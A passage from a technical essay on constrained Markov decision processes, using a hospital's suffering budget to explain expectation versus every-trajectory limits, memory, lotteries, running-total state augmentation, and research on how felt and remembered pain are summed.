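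The changing multiplier is a record of past suffering. In this example, it is always one tenth of the amount by which the patient's running total exceeds the allowance to date. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also interpret their multiplier as a record of how far the robot has fallen behind its requirement.

They prove that, with probability one, the long-run average meets every requirement, and that the reward is close to the optimum if η is small. This guarantee applies to each patient's trajectory, not just to the average across patients. But it holds only in the limit, and a patient's care ends. After twelve months, the patient in the example has had eight strong and four mild treatments, for a total of 72, while the twelve monthly allowances add up to 60. A starting price of 1.2 would have produced exactly 60, but the hospital would need to know roughly the right price in advance.

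In a simulation with four regions to monitor, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran their trained policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) note that each change in the weights on the requirements changes the reward that a learning algorithm is trying to maximise, which makes its errors harder to control. They instead add the accumulated violation to the state and use a fixed rule that penalises further violations more heavily as this total grows. For a system whose transition probabilities are unknown, they prove that both the lost reward and the total violation over T steps grow roughly like √T with high probability. The average of each per step therefore shrinks towards zero, but the total violation may keep growing.

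### Why memory does not improve the averages

An expectation budget gives the hospital no reason to remember a patient's past, provided that it may use lotteries. To see why, take any policy π that depends on history, and let $x_t(s,a)$ be its occupancy measure. Replace it with the memoryless policy q that uses each treatment, in each state and month, as often as π does on average:

$$q_t(a \mid s) = \mathbb{P}^{\pi}(a_t = a \mid s_t = s).$$

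In each month, q by definition chooses each treatment in each state as often as π does. The two policies therefore have the same occupancy measure in any month in which they have the same state probabilities. Both start from the same state probabilities, so their occupancy measures match in month 1. If their occupancy measures match in month t, their state probabilities match in month t + 1, because the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and treatment. Their occupancy measures therefore match in every month. Mean benefit and mean suffering are sums over the occupancy measure, so they are also the same under both policies, for any number of budgets.

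In the earlier two-period example, the careful policy gave the strong treatment only after a painless first period. Half of all patients had one, so the memoryless replacement is the coin flip, which gives the strong treatment with probability 1/2. The means stay the same, but patients lose the guarantee that their total will not exceed 8. The perverse policy has the same memoryless replacement. All three policies have the same occupancy measure, so the linear programme cannot distinguish them.

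Feinstein and colleagues cite a corresponding theorem for discounted problems with several costs. A cost vector is Pareto-optimal if no policy can lower one of its costs without raising another. Memoryless policies can achieve every Pareto-optimal cost vector that policies with memory can, but they may have to randomise. In an example from Feinstein and colleagues, a single decision at the start determines which of two costs will accumulate forever. If the costs are the suffering of two people, every deterministic policy places the whole burden on one of them. Deciding by a coin toss gives each an expected half, though that doesn't settle whether the burden is fair.

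Memory becomes useful if the hospital must keep a promise about averages at every later point, not only at the start. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints*, study a planner whose clients leave as soon as they expect the future to be worse than leaving. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients face a hard month, worth −5 to them, and the other half an easy month, worth 0. Afterwards they are all in the same state. The hospital can then give each patient either a generous month, worth 5 to the patient and 0 to the hospital, or an ordinary month, worth 0 to the patient and 10 to the hospital. Patients facing the hard month will stay only if a generous month follows. A hospital that remembers which patients had the hard month can be generous to them alone and gain 5 per patient on average, while one without memory must be generous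 to everyone and gains nothing.

Lotteries help here as well. If patients lost only 2 in the hard month, a 40% chance of a generous month would be enough to keep them, and the hospital would earn 8 on average. Zhang and colleagues show that a planner without memory or without lotteries can lose an enormous part of its reward. They also give an algorithm that finds the best policy in polynomial time.

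### One lottery, many lotteries or taking turns

Suppose the hospital chooses between the strong and the mild treatment for a patient in each of two identical periods, and the expectation budget for total suffering is 10. The hospital can reach the highest possible mean benefit of 14 in several ways.

| Method | Possible totals | Chance of exceeding 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One coin at the start, for strong twice or mild twice | 4 or 16 | 1/2 |
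| A separate coin in each period | 4, 10 or 16 | 1/4 |
| Strong in period 1, mild in period 2 | 10 | 0 |

The last method is time-sharing, in which the hospital alternates between treatments instead of drawing lots. It needs no memory, because a memoryless policy may depend on the time. It also meets a budget of 10 on every trajectory, although the linear programme only requires a mean of 10. All three methods have the same means, so the programme ranks them equally. An algorithm that returns a corner will return this order or its reverse here, because the policy with two separate coins has two extra actions, so it cannot be a corner.

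With a single coin toss at the start, the hospital must remember the result in period 2. If it instead tosses a separate coin in each period, keeping the same average frequencies, the share of patients above 10 falls from a half to a quarter. Replacing a policy with its memoryless counterpart can therefore reduce the number of patients over the budget as well as increase it.

When care lasts longer, flipping a separate coin for each period partly evens out the suffering a patient accumulates. With 100 periods and a budget of 500, a patient's total has a standard deviation of 30, so large excesses are rare, but about 46% of patients still end above 500. If a single coin flip at the start settles every period, half of all patients end with 800, while under strict alternation every patient ends with 500.

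Time-sharing works so well here because the periods are identical and the budget divides evenly between them. With two periods and a budget of 11, the hospital could give the strong treatment in period 1 and repeat it in period 2 with probability 1/6. The mean benefit would be 15, but one patient in six would reach a total suffering of 16. In the three-month example, an intensive course does more good in month 1 than in month 2, so the hospital cannot swap the two months' treatments without reducing the health benefit.

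If only the averages matter, a single lottery at the start is always enough. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) attributes to Feinberg and Rothblum a theorem that, for a process that eventually ends and has W constraints, some optimal policy begins with a lottery over W + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in exactly one state. *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) likewise mixes N + 1 fixed policies for N constraints in continuous time. A hospital with one budget could thus draw lots between two treatment plans at admission and follow the chosen plan to the end.

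### Finding the best policy without lotteries

A hospital may not want to use lotteries. McMahan argues that deterministic policies are more predictable and make it easier to coordinate several decision-makers, giving the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Ruling out lotteries lowers the benefit, from 7 to 4 in the one-treatment example. It also makes the best policy much harder to find. McMahan credits Feinberg (2000) with proving that finding the best deterministic policy under an expectation budget is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

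A single period is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that patients arrive with one of three equally common conditions, and that a stronger treatment for each condition brings extra benefit and extra suffering:

- condition A: 6 more benefit for 1 more suffering;
- condition B: 10 more benefit for 2 more suffering;
- condition C: 12 more benefit for 3 more suffering.

The mean extra suffering may be at most 5/3, so the hospital can choose the stronger treatment for any set of conditions whose extra suffering adds up to at most 5. If lotteries are allowed, it can find the best policy by starting with the condition that brings the most benefit per unit of suffering and working down the list until the budget runs out. Patients with A and B always get the stronger treatment, those with C get it with probability 2/3, and the mean extra benefit is 8.

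Without lotteries, the best choice is B and C, with a mean of about 7.3. This choice leaves out the condition with the best ratio. The hospital has to compare whole combinations, and there are $2^n$ of them for n conditions. This is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem of packing the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited size.

McMahan's algorithm finds a near-optimal deterministic policy in polynomial time. It looks for the least suffering with which the hospital can achieve a given mean benefit. The state is extended to include the benefit still required. Each decision consists of a treatment and a new requirement for each state that may follow, chosen so that the immediate benefit and the probability-weighted requirements add up to at least the current requirement. Rounding the requirements down keeps their number manageable. The resulting policy meets the budget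 exactly and loses at most ε of the benefit. The bound on the running time grows with the seventh power of the number of periods and with 1/ε³, so halving ε multiplies the bound by eight.

Banning lotteries does not reduce the achievable benefit if chance events in the patient's own history can replace the coin. The careful policy in the two-period example is deterministic but matches the mean benefit of the coin flip. A finely measured state can also replace the coin. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) concerns problems in which the state varies continuously and no single value has positive probability. Deterministic policies are then enough, even with several criteria. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) reports a similar result for a class of constrained problems. A hospital that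 measures blood pressure very precisely, for example, could let the last digits decide who gets which treatment. This rule is formally deterministic, but for the patient it is hardly different from a lottery.

For anytime budgets, McMahan and Zhu prove that deterministic policies with memory do as well as randomised ones, though finding the best one is still NP-hard.

### Long-run averages without a best stationary policy

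The linear programme above covers a fixed number of periods, and its policies may change from one period to the next. If care has no end date and the budget limits the long-run average, a stationary policy, which uses the same rule in every period, is desirable but may not be optimal. Yu and colleagues note that this can happen even if the decision-maker can get from any state to any other, so they have to assume that an optimal stationary policy exists. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe cite an earlier example in which the optimal policy is not stationary and Bellman's principle fails.

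Losing a month's benefit at each switch is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a patient is on either the strong or the mild treatment, with the usual benefits and suffering, and average suffering may be at most 5 per month. Changing treatment takes a month, which brings no benefit and suffering of 5. Ideally the patient would spend half the time on each treatment and almost never switch, for an average benefit of 7. A stationary policy that switches with probability p each month has an average benefit of 7(1 − p), which is 6.3 for p = 0.1 and 6.93 for p = 0.01. But with p = 0 the patient stays on the first treatment for ever, which breaks the budget if that treatment is the strong one and brings a benefit of only 4 if it is the mild one. Every stationary policy that meets the budget can therefore be improved by switching less often, and none reaches 7.

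A policy that changes over time does reach it. The hospital could give the strong treatment for one month, the mild one for one month, then each for two months, each for three, and so on. Switches become rarer, and the averages approach a benefit of 7 and suffering of 5. But the stretches on the strong treatment become longer, and each adds 3 units of suffering a month beyond the allowance before the mild treatment makes up for it. The patient's running total therefore exceeds the allowance to date by more each time, even though the long-run average meets the budget exactly.

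## Budgets met on every trajectory: why the running total is enough

If a suffering budget only has to be met on average, a hospital that uses lotteries gains nothing from remembering a patient's past. A budget that must be met on every trajectory does require the hospital to track the past, but a running total of each patient's suffering is enough, and lotteries no longer help.

### What a hospital without memory loses

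In the left-or-right example from Castellano and colleagues, each move to the left brings one unit of reward and one of damage, so the best policy under a budget of Δ units goes left Δ times and then right. The controller is in the same state before each of these moves, so a stationary policy must go left with the same probability p every time. If p is above zero, the controller goes left Δ + 1 times in a row with probability $p^{\Delta+1}$, which may be tiny but is still positive, so the policy does not meet the budget on every trajectory. The only stationary policy that does always goes right and earns nothing.

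This argument rules out stationary policies, but a memoryless policy may also depend on the time. Such a policy could go left for the first Δ steps and then right, without tracking the damage. This works here because each move left causes exactly one unit of damage, so the time determines the running total.

Castellano and colleagues also simulated a second version, in which going left still brings one unit of reward but causes damage only 60% of the time. Here a clock is not enough. With a budget of 5, a controller that relies on the clock can go left at most five times, because each move might cause damage, so it earns 5. A controller that counts the damage can keep going left until the fifth unit of damage occurs. It always earns at least 5, and on average 5/0.6, or about 8.3.

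McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large even with one state, two actions and two steps. In the first step of their example, the cost is either 0 or B, each with probability 1/2, whatever the decision-maker does. In the second step, one action has a reward of x and a cost of B, and the other has neither. A decision-maker who remembers the first cost takes the rewarding action whenever that cost was 0, and gets an average reward of x/2. Without this memory, the probability p of taking the rewarding action must be the same in both cases. The total cost is then 2B with probability p/2, so only p = 0 keeps the total within the budget, and the reward is zero. The loss is x/2, and x can be any positive number.

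The same proof works in longer problems for a policy whose record omits the suffering from just one period, so the hospital's record must cover every period. The total is enough, without a separate figure for each period.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The solution is state augmentation. Castellano and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state, while McMahan and Zhu add the running total. The two choices are equivalent, since each number is B minus the other. With the remaining budget z, the construction has four steps:

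1. Replace each state s with pairs (s, z). The patient starts at $(s_1, B)$.
2. Remove every action that could push z below zero. An action stays available at (s, z) only if every amount of suffering that it causes with positive probability is at most z.
3. If the patient suffers c and moves to state s′, continue from (s′, z − c).
4. Keep the original rewards and transition probabilities.

The result is an ordinary MDP in which the budget only determines which actions are available. Let $A_t(s,z)$ be the set of available actions, and let $P_t(s', c \mid s,a)$ be the probability that the patient suffers c and moves to s′. Backward induction starts from $V_{H+1}(s,z) = 0$ and uses

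$$V_t(s,z) = \max_{a \in A_t(s,z)} \Big[\, r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s',\,c} P_t(s', c \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s', z-c) \Big].$$

If no action is available, the value is −∞.

In the two-period example with a budget of 8, the patient enters period 2 with z = 8 after a painless first period and with z = 2 after a painful one. The strong treatment causes suffering of 8, so the hospital can give it only at z = 8, for a benefit of 10. At z = 2 the hospital can give only the mild treatment, for a benefit of 4. Backward induction therefore finds the careful policy, whose value at the start is 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 4 = 7.

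In the three-month example, an intensive course causes suffering of 5 and a gentle one causes 1. With a budget of 8, a patient has 3 left after an intensive first month and 7 left after a gentle one. The calculation for month 2 gives the following values.

| State in month 2 | Remaining budget | Available courses | Best course | Expected health, months 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | 3 | Gentle | Gentle | 9.5 |
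| Flare | 7 | Both | Intensive | 11 |
| Stable | 3 | Gentle | Gentle | 17.5 |
| Stable | 7 | Both | Gentle | 17.5 |

The first two rows separate the two patients who shared the entry "flare, month two". For a patient who starts in a flare, the intensive course in month 1 gives an expected health of 3 + 0.8 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 9.5 = 18.9, and the gentle one gives 4 + 0.3 × 17.5 + 0.7 × 11 = 16.95. The hospital therefore starts with the intensive course and uses the gentle one from then on, for a total suffering of exactly 7. The guarantee lowers expected health by 0.3 units from 19.2, the value under the best policy without a budget.

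One can also keep every action available and give a reward of −∞ once z falls below zero. Yu and colleagues attribute this rule to Sootla and colleagues (2022). A finite penalty might not be enough. With a penalty of 1,000, for example, a treatment that exceeds the budget in one patient in a million loses only 0.001 in expected reward, so the hospital might still choose it. *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) proves that as the penalty grows, the best attainable value converges to the best attainable value under an infinite penalty. If the best policy under the infinite penalty has a finite value, it meets the budget with probability one.

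*Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* studies a problem in which the original state already contains the whole past. The remaining budget is therefore a function of the state, so adding it changes nothing. The same would be true for a hospital whose charts list all past suffering.

The hospital must subtract the suffering that actually occurred, not the amount it expected. Suppose the budget in the two-period example is 11. The first period causes suffering of 3 on average, and subtracting this average would leave every patient with 8, enough for the strong treatment. Half the patients would then reach a total of 14. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) describes a direct rule, which subtracts the actual amounts, and a "soft" one, which relies on a learned estimate of future amounts. The two rules are the same if nothing is random.

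### Why nothing else in the history matters

Take two histories that end at the same time t, in the same state s and with the same remaining budget z, and suppose that the hospital has kept the budget so far in both. By the Markov property, any plan for the remaining periods gives the same probabilities of future states, suffering and rewards after either history. The budget also imposes the same condition on the future, because for every later period k

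$$C_t + c_t + \dots + c_k \le B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad c_t + \dots + c_k \le z.$$

A plan that is safe after one history is therefore safe after the other, and it brings the same expected reward after both. If a policy uses different plans after the two histories, the hospital can use the better one after both without losing reward. The running total is thus a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that contains everything relevant to the decision.

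Castellano and colleagues prove this differently for their model, in which each step causes either one unit of damage or none. They first match the policies of the original and augmented processes one to one. The record of damage determines the remaining budget at every step, and changes in the remaining budget determine the damage, so a policy has the same information in both processes. They then add a failure signal, which is 1 when the remaining budget falls below zero and 0 otherwise. Since the signal is never negative, it stays at 0 with probability one exactly when its expected sum is zero. The every-trajectory budget on damage is therefore equivalent to an expectation budget of zero on failures. Expectation budgets require no memory beyond the state, which here is (s, z).

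The proof by McMahan and Zhu also covers negative costs, such as periods of relief, and combines two inductions that run in opposite directions.

The value follows by backward induction. Suppose that no safe policy has an expected reward above $V_{t+1}(s,z)$ from period t + 1 onwards, after any history that ends in (s, z). In period t, a safe policy can only use available actions, because any other action would break the budget with positive probability. Its expected reward is therefore a weighted average over available actions, so it cannot exceed the maximum in the equation for $V_t(s,z)$. Repeating this step back to period 1 shows that even a safe policy with access to the full history cannot do better.

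Safety follows by forward induction. The patient starts with z = B, which is at least zero. If z is at least zero at the start of a period, no available action can push it below zero by the end. The remaining budget therefore never becomes negative, so the running total never exceeds B.

The values alone don't prove that the budget is always met, because they cover only the periods still to come. Suppose that under an anytime budget of 8, a patient suffers 10 and then gets relief worth 4. The patient has 2 left, as does someone who has suffered 6 in total and never exceeded 8. The value of (s, 2) applies only to the second patient, because no future treatment can undo the first one's breach. Forward induction shows that the computed policy never leads to such a breach.

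McMahan and Zhu also work forwards to list the augmented states. They start with $(s_1, B)$ and keep adding the pairs that available actions can lead to. The list is finite if each action can cause only finitely many different amounts of suffering. In the three-month example with a budget of 8, the remaining budget is 8 in month 1, 3 or 7 in month 2, and 2 or 6 in month 3. With two states each month, the hospital has to plan for 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 situations, compared with 42 histories.

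When a budget only has to hold at the end, McMahan and Zhu let the limit vary over time, with no effective limit before the last period. The remaining budget may then fall below zero for a while, provided the hospital is certain of enough relief afterwards.

Both proofs assume that the process ends and that the requirement concerns a sum. Without these assumptions, a best policy with finite memory may not exist. *Attaining Optimal Values under Sure Constraints* (Yamauchi and Tei, 2026) studies requirements that must hold on every possible course of events, including those with probability zero. In one example, the decision-maker can repeat an attempt that succeeds half of the time but must not go on trying forever. Stopping after N attempts gives a success probability of $1 - 2^{-N}$. Another attempt always raises this probability, so no choice of N reaches the limiting value of 1.

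### Looking one step ahead can lead to a dead end

In step 2 of the construction, the hospital removes only the actions that could exceed the budget immediately. A remaining action may still lead to a situation in which every action exceeds the budget.

Suppose the budget in the three-month example is 6. An intensive course in month 1 causes suffering of 5, so it passes the check and leaves 1. A gentle course in month 2 uses the remaining 1. In month 3 the hospital has to choose a course, but even the gentle one would take the total to 7. A hospital that refused any treatment that would exceed the budget, but didn't plan ahead, could end up in this position.

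Backward induction avoids it. In month 3 the value at z = 0 is −∞ because no action is available. In month 2 the value at z = 1 is also −∞ because the only available course leads to z = 0. The intensive course in month 1 leads to z = 1, so its value is −∞ too. The gentle course leaves z = 5, and the same reasoning rules out the intensive course in month 2. The only safe policy is the gentle course throughout, which gives a patient who starts in a flare an expected health of 15.9.

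If the value at the start is −∞, no policy can meet the budget. This happens in the two-period example with a budget of 7, because a painful first period leaves only 1 of it and the mild treatment needs 2.

McMahan and Zhu acknowledge that their list of augmented states may include pairs that no safe policy can reach. They prove that this cannot happen if every state offers an action with no cost, because the decision-maker can then take no-cost actions until the end. Otherwise, a one-step check works only if the hospital compares the budget that would remain with the smallest budget that can be guaranteed from the next situation. In the three-month example, that comparison would rule out the intensive course immediately, because the remaining two months need a budget of at least 2.

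### Why the best safe policy needs no lottery

Suppose that a policy keeps the budget with probability one but sometimes draws lots between treatments. Consider a history h that can occur under the policy, and a treatment a that the policy then gives with positive probability. If giving a and continuing with the policy could break the budget, the total probability of a breach would be at least

$$\mathbb{P}(h) \times \mathbb{P}(a \mid h) \times \mathbb{P}(\text{breach} \mid h, a),$$

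which is positive. This contradicts the assumption that the policy keeps the budget with probability one. Every treatment in the lottery must therefore be safe, together with everything that the policy does afterwards.

The hospital can now drop the lottery. For each treatment in it, the hospital works out the expected reward of giving that treatment and then continuing as before. The lottery's value is a weighted average of these expected rewards, so the treatment with the highest one does at least as well as the lottery. Replacing the lottery with that treatment after every history produces a deterministic policy that is just as safe and earns at least as much.

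This is McMahan and Zhu's derandomisation lemma, and its proof again works in both directions. Going forwards, they show that every history possible under the new policy was also possible under the old one, so the highest possible running total cannot increase. Going backwards, they show that the expected reward after each history is at least as high as under the old policy.

In the two-period example, both treatments keep every patient within a budget of 14. A coin flip between them has a mean benefit of 7, and always giving the strong treatment raises this to 10. But always giving the strong treatment would exceed an expectation budget of 8. The coin flip meets that budget only because the patients who get the mild treatment offset those who get the strong one.

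*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* removes lotteries in another way for a related requirement, that the total reward must have zero variance. The decision-maker can make all of its random draws in advance. If the total is certain before the draws, it stays the same after almost every result of the draws. The decision-maker can therefore pick one such result and follow the deterministic policy it determines.

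*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* also treats guaranteeing a given total as a game. The decision-maker chooses the actions, and an adversary chooses what happens next from the outcomes with positive probability. The decision-maker wins if the total is as required whatever the adversary does. An every-trajectory budget has the same structure, because whether an action is safe depends on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. If a painful first period had a probability of 1% instead of 50%, the hospital would still have to refuse the strong treatment afterwards.

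### Memory and lotteries compared

A limit of 9 in the two-period example separates the contributions of memory and lotteries. The total exceeds 9 only if the hospital gives the strong treatment after a painful first period, which brings the total to 14. The table shows the highest mean benefit under three requirements.

| Requirement | Neither memory nor lotteries | Lotteries only | Memory only | Both |
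|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total of at most 9 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Total never above 9 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| At most a 10% chance of exceeding 9 | 4 | 5.2 | 7 | 7.6 |

Under the expectation budget, a hospital without memory can give the strong treatment with probability 2/3 and achieve a benefit of 8, which memory would not increase. Memory without a lottery is worse here, because the hospital must give the strong treatment either to all patients with a given first period or to none of them, and neither choice makes the mean total exactly 9.

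Under the every-trajectory budget, a lottery does not help the hospital, with or without memory. Without memory, the hospital can never use the strong treatment, even by lottery, and with memory it gets the full benefit of 7 without a lottery.

Under a chance limit, the best policy can require both memory and a lottery. Without memory, the hospital can give the strong treatment to at most one patient in five, which takes one in ten above the suffering limit. With memory but no lottery, it must treat patients with the same first period alike, so it gives the strong treatment only to those whose first period was painless, and the benefit is 7. With both, it can also give the strong treatment to one in five of the other patients, chosen by lot, which raises the benefit to 7.6.

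*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) points to the reason. It concerns a system that must stay within given limits for its whole course with at least a stated probability. Policies that achieve this generally depend on history, so the paper adds components to the state, including one that equals 1 only at the first violation. The expected sum of this component is the probability of ever violating the limits, so the limit on that probability becomes an expectation budget in the augmented process. When the limits are on suffering, the added components record the history the policy needs, and the expectation budget of δ on first violations may then require a lottery. If δ = 0, no lottery is needed, by the derandomisation lemma.

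A limit on the variance of the total reward can also require both memory and randomisation. In an example from *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the second step the decision-maker can add 0 or 1. Only a decision-maker who knows the first reward can make the total exactly 1 every time. If the variance limit is above zero, choosing actions at random can raise the mean reward even for a decision-maker who remembers everything.

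Under a variance limit, a decision-maker that cannot use lotteries may benefit from knowing more of the history than the running total, because an irrelevant past event, such as which of two equivalent states the process passed through, can serve as a coin flip. With lotteries, the current state, the time and the running total are enough.

The result that expectation budgets need no memory depends on knowing the transition probabilities. The memoryless replacement for a policy uses each treatment as often as the original does in each state, and these frequencies depend on those probabilities. If the hospital knows only a range for these probabilities, it may need a different replacement for each possibility. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) studies constrained MDPs with this kind of uncertainty. It adds the remaining budget to the state and proves that policies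 based on the augmented state are optimal.

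## What the running total has to record

The running total is enough only because the budget limits a sum. If the harm of a life is not the sum of the harm in its moments, patients with equal totals may have different amounts of their budgets left, and the hospital needs a different record.

The hospital must be able to update the record using only the old record and the latest period's suffering, and the final record must show whether the patient stayed within the limit. The complete history always meets both requirements, but it grows with every period. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for a record of constant size, and finds a small record for every objective it considers.

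### When moments can be added up

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, set out conditions under which one can add up how a person feels from moment to moment. They start from ratings that people give during an experience, on a scale with a neutral point that is neither good nor bad. They then propose three axioms:

- Adding a neutral stretch of time doesn't change the total.
- Improving any moment never makes the total worse.
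- Replacing one stretch of an experience with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

They prove that these axioms hold exactly when the total is the sum of intensity times duration, after a suitable conversion of the ratings. For suffering, if i(t) is the rating at time t, the total is

$$C = \int v(i(t))\,dt,$$

where v(0) = 0 and v never falls as the rating rises. One number per patient is then enough, but the hospital must choose v before it starts counting. Ten minutes at a rating of 8 and forty minutes at 2 both come to 80 if v leaves the ratings as they are. If v squares them, the totals are 640 and 160. To add the raw ratings, Kahneman and his co-authors need a further axiom, under which equal steps on the scale count equally.

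The third axiom seems false for events. In an example from Kahneman and colleagues, whether a strenuous walk is better than an afternoon with a book depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. They reply that the axiom concerns feelings, and that the effect of the morning must already be part of how the afternoon feels. Suppose a first intensive course damages a patient's nerves, so that a second one hurts more. The hospital enters a larger amount for the second course, and the sum remains correct. But the patient's state must include the nerve damage, because it affects how much the next course will hurt.

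Two of their reservations matter for a lifetime budget. The theory assumes that a rating means the same thing throughout, and they expect this to fail when a person's experiences as a baby are compared with those as an adult. They also apply the theory only where a separate value judgement has made felt experience the relevant standard. The theorem therefore shows what someone who treats the harm of a life as a sum must accept, but it doesn't show that the harm is a sum.

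### Limits that need a different record

A strict cap on each patient's worst moment needs no record of past pain, but a record becomes useful when the limit applies to the average of patients' worst moments. Suppose that pain in period 1 peaks at 2 or 6, with equal probability, and that the average worst moment over both periods may be at most 4. In period 2, a strong treatment has a benefit of 10 and pain that peaks at 6, while a mild one has a benefit of 4 and pain that peaks at 2. The strong treatment doesn't raise the maximum for a patient who has already reached 6, so the best policy gives it to these patients and the mild treatment to the rest, for a mean benefit of 7. Without the record, a hospital could use only the mild treatment, for a benefit of 4.

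The best policy therefore gives the more painful treatment to the patients who have already been in the most pain, whereas a budget on the sum would protect them. *To the Max* (2024) finds that when a decision-maker wants the highest single reward, the best action also depends on the maximum reached so far.

*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds this running maximum M to the state and rewrites the maximum as a sum, so that mathematical tools for sums also apply to it. Each period adds only the amount by which its pain c exceeds the previous maximum, max(c − M, 0). Pain of 2, then 6, then 3 gives increments of 2, 4 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 6.

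**A discounted total.** If suffering in each successive month counts γ times as much as in the month before, with γ below 1, the budget requires

$$c_1 + \gamma c_2 + \gamma^2 c_3 + \dots \le B.$$

After the first month, B − c₁ remains for later months. Dividing by γ expresses this remainder in the next month's units, so the update is z′ = (z − c)/γ. *Sauté RL* (2022) uses this rescaled record because the update is the same every month. The hospital therefore doesn't have to track the date as well.

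Discounting can defeat the purpose of a lifetime limit. With a budget of 8 and γ = 0.9, a patient can suffer 0.8 every month forever, because the remaining budget stays at (8 − 0.8)/0.9 = 8. Kahneman and his co-authors reject discounting for felt experience, since the total does not depend on the date from which someone assesses it. Discounting gives less weight to later suffering, the opposite of a record in which old suffering fades.

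**A recent window.** Suppose no patient may suffer more than 10 in any three consecutive months. One patient suffered 5 and then 1 in the last two months, and another suffered 1 and then 5. Both can suffer up to 4 this month. If they do, the first can suffer up to 5 next month but the second only up to 1, because the 5 has dropped out of the first patient's window but not the second's. The hospital therefore has to store each month's amount separately. For a twelve-month window with whole-number amounts from 0 to 10, the last eleven amounts have 11¹¹ possible combinations, about 285 billion, whereas a lifetime total with a budget of 40 needs only 41 values.

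**Order and recovery.** If pain counts double when the previous month was also painful, the hospital must record last month's pain as well as the running total. If a patient must have two months of rest after a painful course, the hospital must also record how many months have passed since that course. Some people also think a life that begins badly and improves is better than one with the same moments in reverse. Rating each moment separately cannot capture this view, so the record may have to contain the whole sequence.

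| Limit on | What the hospital stores | Update after suffering c |
|---|---|---|
| The sum | Running total C | C + c |
| The worst moment, on average | Running maximum M | The larger of M and c |
| A discounted sum | Rescaled remaining budget z | (z − c)/γ |
| Any k consecutive periods | The last k − 1 amounts | Drop the oldest amount and add c |
| Harm that depends on order | Up to the whole sequence | Append c |

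### Felt pain and remembered pain

The main empirical dispute over adding up moments concerns memory. Redelmeier and Kahneman published a study of it in 1996, with 154 patients undergoing colonoscopy and 133 undergoing lithotripsy, a procedure to break up hardened masses (Shadmehr, 2013). Kahneman and his co-authors report that the colonoscopy patients, at a Toronto hospital, rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total amount of pain on a 10-point scale. The later rating had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst and final ratings during the procedure, but only 0.03 with the procedure's duration, which averaged 23 minutes with a standard deviation of 13 minutes.

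The pattern also held for 53 patients who gave no ratings during the procedure. An observer estimated their discomfort instead, and the average of the observer's worst and final estimates had a correlation of 0.71 with what the patients later reported. The physicians largely ignored duration too, as their opinion on whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic had a correlation of 0.05 with the length of the procedure. A hospital that relied on its staff's overall impressions would therefore probably undercount long periods of pain as well.

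A change can improve one of the two measures and worsen the other. Suppose a patient's ratings are 4, 6 and 8 in three successive minutes. The sum is 18, and the average of the worst and the last is 8. A fourth minute rated 2 raises the sum to 20 but lowers that average to 5. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested such an ending in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the physician left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three extra minutes, which was less painful than what came before. These patients rated the final part at 1.7, compared with 2.5 for the other patients, and the whole procedure at 4.4, compared with 4.9.

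Adding these minutes would count in the hospital's favour if the account were based on memory, but against it if the account were based on moments, unless the minutes were painless. People's own judgement supports the account based on moments when they can see what they are comparing. In an experiment that Kahneman and his co-authors describe, 32 people held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds and then for 30 more while the water warmed by one degree. Asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. But in unpublished experiments, people who compared written descriptions of a short and a long trial almost always preferred the short one.

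Memory still matters, because it affects what patients do next. In the 2003 trial, 45% of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences returned for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the best. The effect of the extra minutes was less certain. Of the patients who had them, 53% returned, compared with 48% of those who didn't, and the difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for the patients' histories and findings. A bad memory can also cause distress later. A sum of moments includes that distress when it occurs, so there is no need to replace the original pain with the memory of it.

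Later research supports the influence of worst and final moments but qualifies it. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined earlier studies and found that this influence was large, robust and stronger than that of duration. In the 2003 trial, however, average pain correlated more strongly with remembered pain (0.56) than the worst moment (0.44) or the final minutes (0.33) did. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) examined 131,575 reports of everyday well-being from 1,889 people. The best or worst experiences and the most recent ones disproportionately influenced later judgements, but the size of this influence depended on how the question was worded.

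For a lifetime budget, the weak effect of duration on remembered suffering is the more serious problem, since a long illness may cause harm mainly because it lasts. If the hospital asks patients once a month how much they suffered, it adds up memories as though they were measurements taken moment by moment. Kahneman and his co-authors suggest asking separately how long an experience lasted and how intense it was on average. The hospital can then multiply the two answers.

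### Time in pain at several intensities

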